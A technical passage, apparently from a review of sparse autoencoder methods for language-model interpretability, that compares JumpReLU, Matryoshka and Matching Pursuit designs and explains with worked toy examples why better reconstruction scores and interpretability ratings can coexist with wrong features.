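For a single latent that matches its feature exactly, switching off an activation of θ adds θ² to the squared error. The slope is therefore p(θ) × (θ² − λ). With λ = 1 and a threshold of 0.8, the bracket is 0.64 − 1 = −0.36, so training raises the threshold. At 1.2 it is 1.44 − 1 = 0.44, so training lowers it. The threshold settles at √λ, which is 1 here. The SAE then outputs 5 for a true activation of 5 and 0 for a true activation of 0.4. It also outputs 0 for a true activation of 0.9, because keeping it would reduce the squared error by only 0.81 while adding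 a penalty of 1.

To estimate the slope from a batch, training uses the inputs whose pre-activations fall within a narrow window around the threshold. In code, this amounts to pretending that the step is a short ramp. For a window of width ε, the program uses these made-up derivatives inside the window and 0 outside it:

derivative of the firing count with respect to θᵢ: −1/ε

derivative of the latent's activation with respect to θᵢ: −θᵢ/ε

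The output still has a sharp jump, and only the backward pass, which computes gradients, uses the ramp. This method is called a straight-through estimator. *Jumping Ahead* justifies its use here by showing that averaging these substitute gradients over a batch gives a standard statistical estimate of the true gradient.

If the window width ε is very small, few inputs fall inside the window and the estimate is noisy. A large ε biases the estimate by including inputs too far from the threshold. With activations scaled to a mean squared length of 1, a width of 0.001 worked across the models and layers tested. The shape of the window made little difference.

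The sparsity term trains only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights are trained on the reconstruction error alone, so the penalty doesn't push activations down. Each latent also activates independently of the others, which avoids TopK's sort.

L0 again depends on λ, though. Bussmann and colleagues object that reaching a particular L0 requires costly tuning, and that earlier comparisons set JumpReLU SAEs against others with noticeably different sparsity. They go too far in saying that JumpReLU can't have an explicit target, because *Jumping Ahead* includes a version that does. It replaces the penalty with

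λ × (L0 / target − 1)²

A target L0 in the loss still controls sparsity less reliably than a fixed count. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs this way with a target of 256 while adding noise to the pre-activations. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203, and at another setting it was 30% above the target. TopK and BatchTopK kept their counts with the same kind of noise. Ordinary training doesn't add this noise, but the result shows why anyone comparing these designs should check the L0 actually reached.

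### Matryoshka SAEs

All three rules still reward feature absorption. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a latent for female names that stops firing on "Lily" once that name has its own latent. The paper also describes two related distortions. In feature splitting, a latent for punctuation marks disappears, leaving separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks. In feature composition, independent concepts such as "red" and "triangle" merge into one latent.

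Their remedy is to make the early part of the dictionary work alone. They put the latents in a fixed order and choose a set M of increasing sizes. For each size m in M, the first m latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the rest:

x̂_m = b_dec + Σ_{i ≤ m} zᵢdᵢ

loss = Σ_{m ∈ M} ‖x − x̂_m‖² + αL_aux

L_aux is Gao and colleagues' loss term for dead latents, and α is its weight. For the language model Gemma-2-2B, the nested dictionary sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while the last 34,816 contribute only to the full one. The design is named after Russian nesting dolls and adapts an earlier method for training embeddings that remain useful when shortened.

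A dictionary of two latents shows why this favours general concepts. Let u and v be perpendicular unit vectors, with u the direction for punctuation and v the direction for commas. A quarter of punctuation marks are commas, which have activation u + v, and the rest have activation u.

An SAE could learn u and v, in which case both latents fire on commas and L0 is 1.25. It could also learn u and a combined comma direction along u + v. The first latent then doesn't fire on commas, which is called absorption. Both solutions give perfect reconstruction, but the second has an L0 of 1, so training with an ordinary sparsity objective favors absorption.

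The nested loss also requires the first latent to reconstruct the input alone. If that latent represents u and fires on every mark, it misses only v on commas, for an average squared error of 0.25. If it doesn't fire on commas, it misses all of u + v there, which has a squared length of 2, so the average error is 0.5. Putting the combined comma latent first raises the error to 0.75, because three quarters of the marks are not commas. The nested loss therefore favours a general punctuation latent that also fires on commas, provided the sparsity pressure isn't too strong.

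However, the loss doesn't favour a pure punctuation latent. Tilting the first direction about 9 degrees from u towards v lowers the summed error from 0.25 to about 0.21, because the first latent then covers part of what it would otherwise miss on commas. The loss trains early latents to reconstruct well on their own, and mixing in a frequent special case can help them do that.

The nesting is independent of the rule that decides which latents fire. On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues applied BatchTopK once to the full dictionary, so each prefix uses only those of its latents that BatchTopK kept. In a toy model, they used ReLU latents with an L1 penalty and drew ten prefix lengths at random for each batch. They kept the prefix lengths fixed for Gemma because this gave slightly better scores.

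The program runs the encoder once and builds the reconstructions by adding each group of latents to a running total. Even so, five nested dictionaries made training take about 50% longer. Once trained, a Matryoshka SAE runs like any other SAE of the same width.

### Matching Pursuit SAEs

The encoders described so far compare x with all their patterns at once. This works well when the decoder directions are nearly perpendicular. If two directions are similar, content along one also produces a large pre-activation for the other, and the SAE may select both. Costa, Fel and colleagues point out in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) that one-pass methods are guaranteed to find the right latents only if the directions overlap only slightly. The directions for related concepts may well overlap more than that.

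Their design uses Matching Pursuit, an algorithm that Mallat and Zhang published in 1993. It keeps track of a residual r, the part of the activation not yet explained, which starts as x minus a bias. Each step does the following:

1. Compute dᵢ · r for every latent i and choose the latent with the largest value.
2. Add that value to the latent's activation.
3. Subtract the value times dᵢ from r.

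In a two-dimensional example with no bias, three latents have directions d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0.8, 0.6) and d₃ = (0, 1). The activation is x = (5, 1) = 5d₁ + d₃.

| Step | Residual before | d₁ · r | d₂ · r | d₃ · r | Choice | Residual after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 1) | 5 | 4.6 | 1 | Latent 1, at 5 | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | Latent 3, at 1 | (0, 0) |

A one-pass rule that kept the two largest values in the first row would choose latents 1 and 2. Latent 2 scores 4.6 almost entirely because it resembles latent 1. After the subtraction, its score drops to 0.6 and latent 3 has the highest score. A trained TopK encoder has its own weights and could learn to avoid this mistake, but it still has to select all its latents at once.

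After each step, the residual is perpendicular to the direction just chosen, so its length can't increase. A researcher can therefore run more steps on a trained SAE without making the reconstruction worse, unlike with TopK. The number of steps can be fixed, or the search can stop when the residual is small enough. The synthetic experiments in the longer companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), ended the search at a residual length of 0.05 or when the set of active latents stopped changing.

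Costa and colleagues argue that this procedure suits hierarchies in which general and specific concepts have perpendicular directions but concepts at the same level may overlap. The search can account for the general concept first, then find the specific one in what remains. On images of handwritten digits, they found that the latents chosen in early steps tended to resemble whole digits, and those chosen later resembled pen strokes.

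However, the search is greedy and never reconsiders a choice. With the same three latents, let x = (1, 1), an equal mix of d₁ and d₃. The values are 1, 1.4 and 1, so the search picks latent 2 first. The residual is (−0.12, 0.16), and the next step adds latent 3 at 0.16. The remaining squared error is 0.0144, less than 1% of the activation's squared length of 2. This is an excellent score by the standard reconstruction measure, even though almost all of the reconstruction comes from latent 2, whose feature is not present in x.

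*From Flat to Hierarchical* acknowledges that the method is greedy and may be poorly suited to flat or categorical structure. It presents the design as a tool for studying one kind of structure rather than as a superior SAE.

The decoder directions also serve as the encoder's patterns, which roughly halves the number of parameters. Computation is slower, though, because each step depends on the result of the previous one. In the plain form of the algorithm, choosing 40 latents requires comparing a residual with the whole dictionary 40 times, while TopK needs only one comparison.

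### The designs side by side

The table includes the L1 baseline and its gated and annealed successors.

| Design | How it imposes sparsity | What it learns | Extra cost | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Penalty on the sum of activations | Encoder and decoder | None (baseline) | Polysemantic neurons |
| Gated | L1 penalty on gate values | Encoder, decoder, and a scale and second bias per latent | Second decoder pass in training | Shrinkage |
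| p-annealed | Penalty that moves from a sum towards a count | Encoder and decoder | Annealing schedule to tune | Shrinkage |
| TopK | Keeps the k largest activations per input | Encoder and decoder | Partial sort, and about 10% more compute for AuxK | Shrinkage, and no direct control of L0 |
| BatchTopK | Keeps the n × k largest in a batch of n, then uses one threshold at inference | Encoder and decoder, with the threshold estimated from training batches | Sort across the batch, plus AuxK | Same number of latents for every input |
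| JumpReLU | Penalty on the number of firing latents | Encoder, decoder and one threshold per latent | Window width and λ to tune | Shrinkage, and the gated design's extra loss term |
| Matryoshka | Any of the rules above, often BatchTopK | Encoder and decoder, with early latents able to reconstruct alone | About 50% longer training with five prefixes | Splitting, absorption and composition |
| Matching Pursuit | Limit on the number of steps or the size of the residual | One set of directions for encoding and decoding | One pass over the dictionary per step | Redundant choices among overlapping directions |

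## Why better reconstruction can come with wrong features

The designs described so far limit activity in different ways, but they all aim for an accurate reconstruction from few latents. The best solution to that problem is often not the model's own features, so a better score need not mean better features. This happens even in toy models where researchers choose the features themselves and an SAE could in principle find them all.

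### Feature absorption in numbers

Suppose a parent feature, such as "starts with S", is present on 20% of inputs. Its child, such as the word "short", is present on a quarter of those inputs and no others. Their directions, p and c, are perpendicular unit vectors, and each feature has strength 1 when present. The activation is then p on 15% of inputs, p + c on 5%, and 0 on the rest.

A faithful dictionary has one latent for the parent direction p and one for the child direction c, so its expected L0 is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25. An absorbed dictionary also has two latents, but the first fires only when the parent is present without the child, and the second has the direction p + c. At most one of them fires on any input, and the expected L0 is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20.

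| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbed dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 1 | 1 |
| L0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Recall of the parent latent | 1 | 0.75 |
| F1 of the parent latent | 1 | 0.86 |
| Cosine between the child latent and c | 1 | 0.71 |

As in the punctuation example, the absorbed dictionary scores better on the proxy metrics but worse on every measure in the table that uses the true features. Its second latent still detects the child feature perfectly, but the latent's direction is an equal mix of the parent and child features. Adding it to an activation to strengthen "short" therefore also strengthens "starts with S" by the same amount.

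Training can reach this solution by a smooth path. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe a family of dictionaries with a setting δ that runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (absorbed):

parent latent: encoder p − δc, decoder p

child latent: encoder c, decoder c + δp

When both features are present, the parent latent's activation is 1 − δ and the child latent's is 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)p + c + δp = p + c, which is exact for every δ. The average sum of activations, which the L1 penalty charges for, is

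0.15 × 1 + 0.05 × (2 − δ) = 0.25 − 0.05δ

Each small step towards absorption therefore lowers the loss. The reduction is smaller if decoder directions must have length 1, because c + δp is longer than 1, but full absorption still lowers the sum to about 0.22. The proof covers only this family of dictionaries, so it doesn't show that absorption is the best solution overall.

Training experiments also support this. Chanin and colleagues trained an L1 SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature (the child) fired only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child's latent but still recovered the two unrelated features.

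Absorption can also be partial. When the parent feature's strength varied, a single merged latent could no longer give both features their correct strengths, so the parent latent fired weakly as a correction, with an activation of 0.22 where it should have been 1. When the child feature appeared without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent's activation on inputs containing both features was 0.67. Whether a partly absorbed latent counts as firing therefore depends on the threshold the researcher chooses.

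Absorption also occurs in language models. In an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, one latent detects tokens starting with S (F1 of 0.81) but doesn't fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, and switching it off makes the model worse at naming the word's first letter. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" direction from that latent, switching the latent off no longer had a significant effect. Later benchmarks measure how common absorption is in different SAE variants.

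A strong sparsity penalty can also have the opposite result, in which the parent survives and the children disappear. Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calls this absorption too, although it is a different fault. Suppose k children of one parent are active at once, such as apple, banana and pear for fruit, and each adds a distinguishing part of length α. Separate latents for the children reconstruct everything at a penalty of kλ. A single shared latent costs only λ but misses the distinguishing parts, for an error of kα². The shared latent is cheaper when λ exceeds

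λ_c = α²k / (k − 1)

With two active children and α = 0.5, the boundary is 0.5. So the same activations can yield separate latents for individual fruits or one latent for fruit in general, depending on a penalty the researcher sets.

### Feature hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrower dictionary has less room for specialised latents like the one for "short", so it suffers less absorption. But it has to leave some features out, and training to minimise reconstruction error favours latents that each capture a little of those missing features. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) named this fault "hedging" in *Feature Hedging*.

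Suppose an autoencoder has only one latent for the same parent and child, and it uses the same direction for encoding and decoding. If that direction is p, the latent misses c on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. Turning the direction about 17 degrees towards c lowers the error to 0.035. The latent then reconstructs the parent slightly worse when the parent is alone, but recovers some of the child on the joint inputs. It fires on the same 20% of inputs either way, so L0 is unchanged. This turned direction gives the lowest error because it captures the most squared length, as in principal component analysis. Its cosine is 0.96 with the parent and 0.29 with the child.

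A latent can mix correlated features even without a strict hierarchy between them. In one-latent SAEs trained on two features, Chanin and colleagues found that positive correlation mixed some of the second feature into the latent, though a strong enough L1 penalty could prevent it. With negative correlation, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and the penalty didn't help because this mixing never makes the latent fire more often. When the features were independent, the latent contained none of the second feature. That feature, present on 20% of inputs, was instead included in the decoder's constant vector at a strength of 0.2.

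To look for hedging in Gemma-2-2B, researchers added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old latents had partly represented features that lacked their own latents, the old latents' decoder directions should shift along those of the new ones. The shift was far larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than in wider ones, but even at 65,536 latents, the largest size tested, it was above the level expected from random directions.

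BatchTopK SAEs showed more hedging than L1 SAEs in these tests. Chanin and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty suppresses some of the positive mixing. The BatchTopK SAEs also had a default L0 of only 25, and a low L0 itself causes mixing.

Widening a dictionary therefore reduces hedging but increases absorption. Matryoshka SAEs have both problems, because the inner levels that discourage absorption are themselves narrow SAEs and so hedge. In the earlier example, hedging tilted the punctuation latent 9 degrees towards commas. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance between absorption and hedging by reweighting the levels, but they didn't eliminate either.

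### When L0 is too low

An SAE with enough latents can still mix features if too few of them may fire at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, built a toy model with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions and random correlations between them. On average, 11 features are present on an input, so the true L0 is 11. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 50 latents at three settings:

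| L0 of the SAE | What it learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes correlated features, with the worst damage to frequent features |
| 11 | The true features |
| 18 | Some latents mix features, but many are correct |

An SAE built from the true features and forced to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 4.88, while the trained SAE with the mixed latents reached 2.73. An SAE limited to five directions for eleven features reconstructs better if each direction carries parts of several features that tend to occur together.

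Training for better reconstruction can undo a correct solution when L0 is set too low. In a smaller toy model with five features and a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the true features but set L0 to 1.8, and the latents drifted away from those features. Four of the latents took on a positive amount of the fifth feature when it was positively correlated with theirs, and a negative amount when the correlation was negative.

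They also prove that the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error when some inputs have more features than the SAE may use. Suppose feature j is present but its latent isn't selected, while latent i fires. Adding a small amount ε of direction j to latent i's direction reduces the error on such inputs in proportion to ε. On other inputs, the error grows only with ε², so a small enough ε always reduces the total error.

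However, the proof explains less than they claim. The gain depends on the product of two feature strengths, which is always positive, so the proof predicts positive mixing even for negatively correlated features. It also predicts mixing between uncorrelated features, which their experiments did not show. These mismatches probably arise because the proof assumes an SAE without biases. A trained SAE can put the average amount of a missing feature into its constant vector, as the one-latent SAE did for independent features. The latents then improve reconstruction only by tracking deviations from that average, and those deviations follow the correlation between the features.

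This undermines the usual way of ranking variants, which is to plot error against L0. In the 50-feature toy model, trained SAEs reconstructed better than the true features at every L0 below 11, so such a plot would lead a researcher to reject a method that found exactly the right features. If the true L0 is 200 and one variant has a lower error than another at an L0 of 50, it may have better features or may just mix them more effectively, and a researcher can't tell which from the plot.

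How often this matters depends on the true L0 of language models, which is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it from the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions. These directions become more alike when many latents contain some of the same frequent feature, and in the toy model the average was lowest at the true L0. For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they estimate an L0 of roughly 200 to 250, close to the L0 at which the SAEs did best on a set of over 100 classification tasks. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

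The estimate is rough. Some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the method mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low. There may be no single right value, because one setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others. The best L0 also depends on width. In the toy model it fell from 11 to about 7.6 when the SAE had only 25 latents, so matching L0 isn't enough to make a comparison between SAEs of different widths fair.

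The activation rule also matters. JumpReLU SAEs stayed close to the toy model's true L0 over a wide range of penalties, whereas the researcher sets the L0 of a BatchTopK SAE directly. Correcting a bad choice late in training may not work. BatchTopK SAEs that started at an L0 of 20 and moved down to 11 found the true features, but those that started at 2 and moved up kept many wrong ones.

### Many dictionaries, one perfect score

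Reconstruction can also fail to single out any dictionary. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, prove this for the simplest possible signal, one that varies along a single direction v. An activation is then a·v for some number a. The obvious dictionary has a latent along v, but take any perpendicular direction u and define two latents:

d₁ = cos θ · v + sin θ · u

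d₂ = cos θ · v − sin θ · u

If both fire at a/(2 cos θ), for positive a, the u parts cancel and the sum is exactly a·v. A second pair, pointing the opposite way, handles negative a. This works for every angle θ between 0 and 90 degrees, so infinitely many dictionaries reconstruct the signal perfectly. When θ is large, replacing u with a different direction perpendicular to v gives a dictionary whose latents barely resemble the original ones.

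With k of at least 2, the TopK objective doesn't favor any of these dictionaries, since all have zero error and use at most k latents. An L1 penalty favors latents that lie along v, because they minimize the sum of the activations, a/cos θ. With a = 5 and θ = 60 degrees, the sum is 10, compared with 5 for an aligned latent. Removing the L1 penalty eliminates the shrinkage it causes, but also removes one influence on which dictionary the SAE learns.

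Language models produce a few extremely large activation values, which cause one direction to carry 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers that Delisle and Tan studied. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 from different random starting points and ranked the latents by how much removing each one worsened the model's predictions. Only about 6% of the top 50 had a close match in another run. Adding an L1 penalty to the same SAEs raised this to 95%, while L0 and the reconstruction error outside the dominant direction each changed by less than 1%. Two SAEs can therefore score about the same on the usual metrics and differ almost completely in their most influential latents.

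Agreement between runs doesn't make the latents correct. The penalty also raised the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction from about 65 to 1,307, and these still made up 73% of the top 50, whereas the one-direction argument would suggest a single clean latent. The proof covers only a signal with one direction and doesn't show that every feature is equally undetermined. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training, matches among the top 50 rose sharply in the affected models, but only 44% to 68% of all latents recurred, so something else must cause the rest of the disagreement.

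The dominant direction also inflates explained variance. An SAE that reconstructs this direction almost perfectly gets a high score even if it reconstructs the other directions poorly. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan report SAEs that explain 99.96% of the total variance but leave 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

### What a one-pass encoder can miss

Even with the right dictionary, an SAE needs a way to select which latents should fire. Searching for the best sparse code separately for each input is slow, so an SAE trains one encoder that computes each code in a single pass. This is called amortisation, and the amortisation gap is how far the encoder's code falls short of the best code for the same dictionary. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and colleagues prove that a linear encoder followed by a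 simple nonlinearity cannot always find the best code.

The pentagon from the earlier toy models is a small example. Five features lie in a plane, 72 degrees apart, and only one is present at a time, with a strength between 1 and 5. The decoder has all five directions exactly right. A search can easily find the code, because each activation points along one of these directions.

Detecting the right feature is harder for a ReLU latent, because it compares its own match with a fixed threshold. A neighbouring feature at strength 5 produces a match of 5 × cos 72°, or about 1.55, so the threshold must be at least that high to prevent a false alarm. It must also be below 1 to detect the latent's own feature when that feature is weak, so no threshold meets both conditions. Turning the encoder's pattern away from one neighbour doesn't help, because that brings it closer to the other.

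A TopK encoder with k = 1 solves this case because the correct latent always has the largest match. When several features are present, interference can still make the encoder select the wrong latents. Matching Pursuit SAEs address this problem.

Differences between encoders complicate comparisons of reconstruction. A good dictionary may reconstruct poorly because its encoder can't use it well, and a new variant may reconstruct better because of its encoder, without having better directions. The second effect seems to explain much of the gated SAE's lead.

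### When the objective does find the features

The four-feature SAE recovered independent features exactly, and the 50-feature SAE did so even with correlated features. In both cases the features were linear and perpendicular, no feature strictly implied another, and the SAE had one latent per feature. The 50-feature SAE also needed the correct L0. Correlation therefore doesn't prevent recovery by itself, but it becomes harmful when the SAE has too few latents or may use too few at a time.

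Donoho and Elad showed in 2003 that, for a known dictionary, if a sparse code uses fewer than (1 + 1/μ)/2 directions, no other code for the same vector uses as few. Here μ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the dictionary. With μ = 0.1, this guarantees uniqueness only for codes with at most five active directions, far below the usual L0 of 20 to 200. Larger codes may still be unique, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

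Learning an unknown dictionary is harder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite algorithms that recover a dictionary exactly if it is complete, with as many directions as the space has dimensions. For larger dictionaries, they cite a result by Wu and Yu that the true dictionary is a local solution of an L1 problem if the codes are sparse enough relative to μ. This guarantees that the true dictionary is stable against small changes, but not that training will reach it from a random start.

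Language models probably violate several of these conditions. In the hedging paper, Chanin and colleagues say current SAEs almost certainly have fewer latents than the models have features, and they expect nearly every feature to correlate with others. Hierarchies are common in language too, since every word with its own latent also belongs to broader categories. The toy results don't show how much damage this does in a given SAE. Researchers try to measure it with large synthetic benchmarks that combine many of these difficulties.

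## Reconstruction curves and interpretability ratings

Researchers introduced most SAE variants with curves showing how well the SAEs reconstruct activations at each level of sparsity, and ratings of how understandable their latents are, as evidence. The toy models show that a better curve can come with worse features. Even so, the curves were the main argument for each new design in 2024, and they still appear in papers from 2026.

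### Drawing and reading a frontier

Comparing one SAE from each variant rarely settles which variant is better, because one SAE usually has the lower L0 and the other the better reconstruction. Researchers therefore train several SAEs of each variant with the same language model, layer, training text and dictionary width, changing only the setting that controls sparsity (k for TopK and λ for the L1, gated and JumpReLU designs). They measure L0 and reconstruction on new text and plot one against the other. Each variant's frontier joins those of its runs that none of its other runs beats on both measures.

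The curves show which variant reconstructs better at a given L0 and how many active latents each variant needs to reach a given reconstruction quality. If one variant's curve is better everywhere, researchers call it a Pareto improvement. If the curves cross, the choice depends on the L0 a researcher wants.

SAEs of equal width can require different amounts of compute. To equalise compute, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared gated SAEs of 131,072 latents with baselines of 196,608, which helps the baseline because wider dictionaries reconstruct better. In *Jumping Ahead*, every SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens.

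The curve also depends on how well each variant's training runs went. Two of the baseline SAEs in the gated paper, trained on the same layer of Gemma-7B at the same learning rate, had similar L0s (25 and 28), but one recovered 90.7% of the loss and the other 97.2%. The worse run had the weaker sparsity penalty, but only 3% of its latents were still alive. Relying on that run alone would have made the baseline's curve much worse.

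L0 also counts a barely active latent as much as a strongly active one. Gao and colleagues found that training an L1 SAE with a low penalty and then discarding its weak activations sometimes works better than training it with a higher penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues suspect that low-compute pruning after training could close part of the gap between baseline and gated SAEs.

### What loss recovered hides

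The zeroing baseline inflates loss recovered most in the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. At layer 20 of Gemma-7B, zeroing the residual stream raises cross-entropy from 2.54 to 19.59. The table shows four SAEs from that layer, including one trained on the output of the layer's MLP, a block that adds its result to the residual stream.

| SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | Cross-entropy with SAE | Increase over intact model |
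|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, residual stream | 27.8 | 97.15% | 3.028 | 0.486 |
| Gated, residual stream | 28.0 | 98.53% | 2.793 | 0.251 |
| Gated, residual stream | 12.3 | 97.14% | 3.029 | 0.487 |
| Baseline, MLP output | 24.5 | 82.67% | 2.568 | 0.025 |

At an L0 of 28, the gated SAE leads by only 1.4 percentage points of loss recovered, but it increases cross-entropy by about half as much. Loss-recovered scores cluster near 100% because the metric's denominator is 17, while the differences in cross-entropy between usable SAEs are a few tenths.

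Loss recovered is even less reliable for comparing SAEs at different sites. The MLP SAE has by far the lowest loss recovered in the table, yet inserting it raises cross-entropy by only about a nineteenth as much as inserting the residual-stream baseline. Zeroing the MLP output raises cross-entropy by only 0.15, so even a small increase from the SAE greatly lowers its loss recovered.

At one attention site in Gemma-7B, two SAEs with an L0 of 0.0 recovered more than 121% of the loss. Their latents almost never fired, so they replaced the activation with little more than a constant. Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced this to a mismatch between the text they used and the text Gemma was trained on, which meant that replacing the activations at that site with their average could lower the loss.

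Using loss recovered instead of raw loss doesn't change the ranking of SAEs at a single site. As Rajamanoharan and colleagues point out, loss recovered is a linear rescaling of the raw loss, so the curves keep their shape. The main risk is misjudging the size of a difference or averaging scores from different sites. *Jumping Ahead*, from the same group, switched to the raw increase in loss.

### The claims of 2024

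Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that at many sites gated SAEs need half as many active latents as the baseline to recover the same loss. The table includes such a case, where the gated SAE has an L0 of 12.3 and the baseline has an L0 of 27.8.

Gao and colleagues compared TopK SAEs with several other designs on GPT-2 small. With 32,768 latents, TopK had lower squared error than L1 SAEs at a given L0 and was comparable to gated SAEs. At an L0 of 128, the difference in error between TopK and L1 SAEs grew with width. When they inserted the reconstructions into the model, TopK reconstructions raised its prediction loss less than those of the other designs with the same squared error, which suggests that TopK's errors fall more on parts of the activation that matter little for prediction.

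*Jumping Ahead* covers three sites in each of three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than gated SAEs and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. The paper calls the design a "mild improvement", partly because it takes less compute to train.

In all three papers, the new variant matched or beat everything its inventors compared it with. But each team trained its own versions of the other designs, and training can go badly wrong, so small leads deserve some suspicion.

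Better reconstruction may also come with more latents that are hard to interpret. In the JumpReLU results, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than gated SAEs did, and such latents tend to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the dictionary, or fewer than 80 latents. But 70 of them would account for at least 7 of the latents active on an average token, a sizeable share when L0 is below 100. *Jumping Ahead* suggests that gated SAEs may already be close to the best reconstruction possible without these high-frequency latents. If so, some of the newer designs' lead in reconstruction comes from them.

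### Human ratings of latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues checked whether better reconstruction made the latents harder or easier to understand. Five raters judged 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B, and seven judged 192 from Gemma-7B. All were authors or colleagues with experience of interpreting latents. They saw the latents in random order without knowing the SAE type, layer or site, except that they rated Gemma's attention latents in a separate batch.

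For each latent, the rater looked for an explanation of its behaviour, especially on the texts that activated it most, then marked it as interpretable (2), maybe interpretable (1) or not interpretable (0). The analysis matched each gated latent with a baseline latent from the same model, layer and site, scored by the same rater, giving 171 pairs.

Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average on a two-point scale, equivalent to about one latent in eight moving up a step. The confidence interval ran from 0 to 0.26 (labeled 90% in the main text but 95% in a figure caption). A one-sided test gave p = 0.06, so the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. This does not show that the two variants are equal, since the interval includes a gated lead of up to 0.26.

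The results behind this average also varied by site. Gated latents led the baseline by 0.40 on MLP outputs (p = 0.003) and by 0.05 on attention outputs, but the baseline led by 0.07 on the residual stream. The MLP result remains significant after correcting for testing three sites, but it comes from a follow-up analysis of only 57 pairs.

The human study in *Jumping Ahead* covered 81 SAEs, with L0s near 20, 75 and 150. Five raters each judged one latent per SAE, giving 405 ratings. They saw examples from the latent's full activation range and decided whether it mostly had a single meaning. Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs received similar ratings. But with 135 ratings per design, the share of "yes" answers would have to differ by about 12 percentage points to stand out from chance, assuming roughly half the answers are "yes". A study of this size can rule out a large loss of interpretability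 but is probably too small to detect a modest gain.

### Automated interpretability scores

A language model can rate far more latents than a few colleagues can. Bills and colleagues proposed the usual procedure in 2023 for single neurons, and SAE researchers adopted it. The version in *Jumping Ahead* uses Google's Gemini Flash and works as follows:

1. Collect texts that activate the latent to different degrees, and convert its activation on each token to a whole number from 0 to 10.
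2. Show Gemini Flash the texts and the numbers, and ask for a description of what the latent responds to.
3. Give Gemini Flash the description and the texts without the numbers, and ask it to predict the latent's activation on every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true activations.

A latent that fires on French words should score close to 1 if its description is "French words" and Gemini Flash recognises French, while a latent with no discernible pattern should score close to 0.

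The procedure scored 1,000 latents from each of 154 SAEs, and the designs' average scores differed only slightly. JumpReLU averaged slightly higher than gated, but scores varied far more between latents of the same design. The comparison also pooled SAEs with very different L0s. Even a randomly initialised SAE had an average score clearly above zero.

Part of the problem is that the predictions in step 3 are for the same texts that Gemini Flash saw when it wrote the description, and all of them activate the latent somewhere. The test is therefore unlikely to catch a description that is too broad, like "the word stop" in the earlier example. The score also depends on how well Gemini Flash describes patterns and follows descriptions, which has nothing to do with the SAE's design.

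More fundamentally, the score can be perfect even when the features are wrong. In the earlier absorption example, the "starts with S" feature is present on 20% of inputs, but the absorbed latent doesn't fire on "short", so it fires on only 15%. If the description is "starts with S", predictions that follow it exactly have a correlation of 0.84 with the latent's firing. If the description adds "except the word short", the correlation is 1. The other latent fires only on "short", so it also scores 1 with an accurate description. The absorbed dictionary can therefore get the same perfect score as the faithful one. The procedure doesn't use decoder directions, so it can't detect that the "short" latent's direction is half "starts with S".

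### Further measures from the TopK paper

Gao and colleagues doubted that reconstruction and ratings that mostly measure recall were enough, so they added several other measures. Besides testing latents against 61 labelled datasets, they used an automatic method that describes a latent as a set of short token patterns with wildcards. These descriptions are much cruder than English ones, but checking them takes little enough compute to measure both precision and recall. Descriptions of TopK latents had over 1.5 times the recall and slightly more than 0.9 times the precision of descriptions of latents from L1 SAEs with the same width and similar L0.

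They also replaced the latents' true activations with those predicted from the token patterns, then ran the language model with the predicted values. This measures how much of its performance the model keeps when it relies only on the explained part of the SAE. On GPT-2 small, the patterns preserved more of the performance than a description based on pairs of adjacent tokens.

In another test, Gao and colleagues switched off one latent at a time and measured how widely the model's next-token scores changed over 16 positions. The effective share of scores affected was 10% to 14% for latents, compared with 60% for single entries of the residual stream. They considered narrow effects a good sign because they hypothesized that a model's real features have specific consequences.

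The best sparsity depends on which of these measures is used. Raising L0 worsened the token-pattern descriptions but improved the scores on labelled datasets and narrowed the effects of latents, until L0 came close to the dimension of the activations. A wider dictionary generally improved all of these measures.

### The same evidence in 2026

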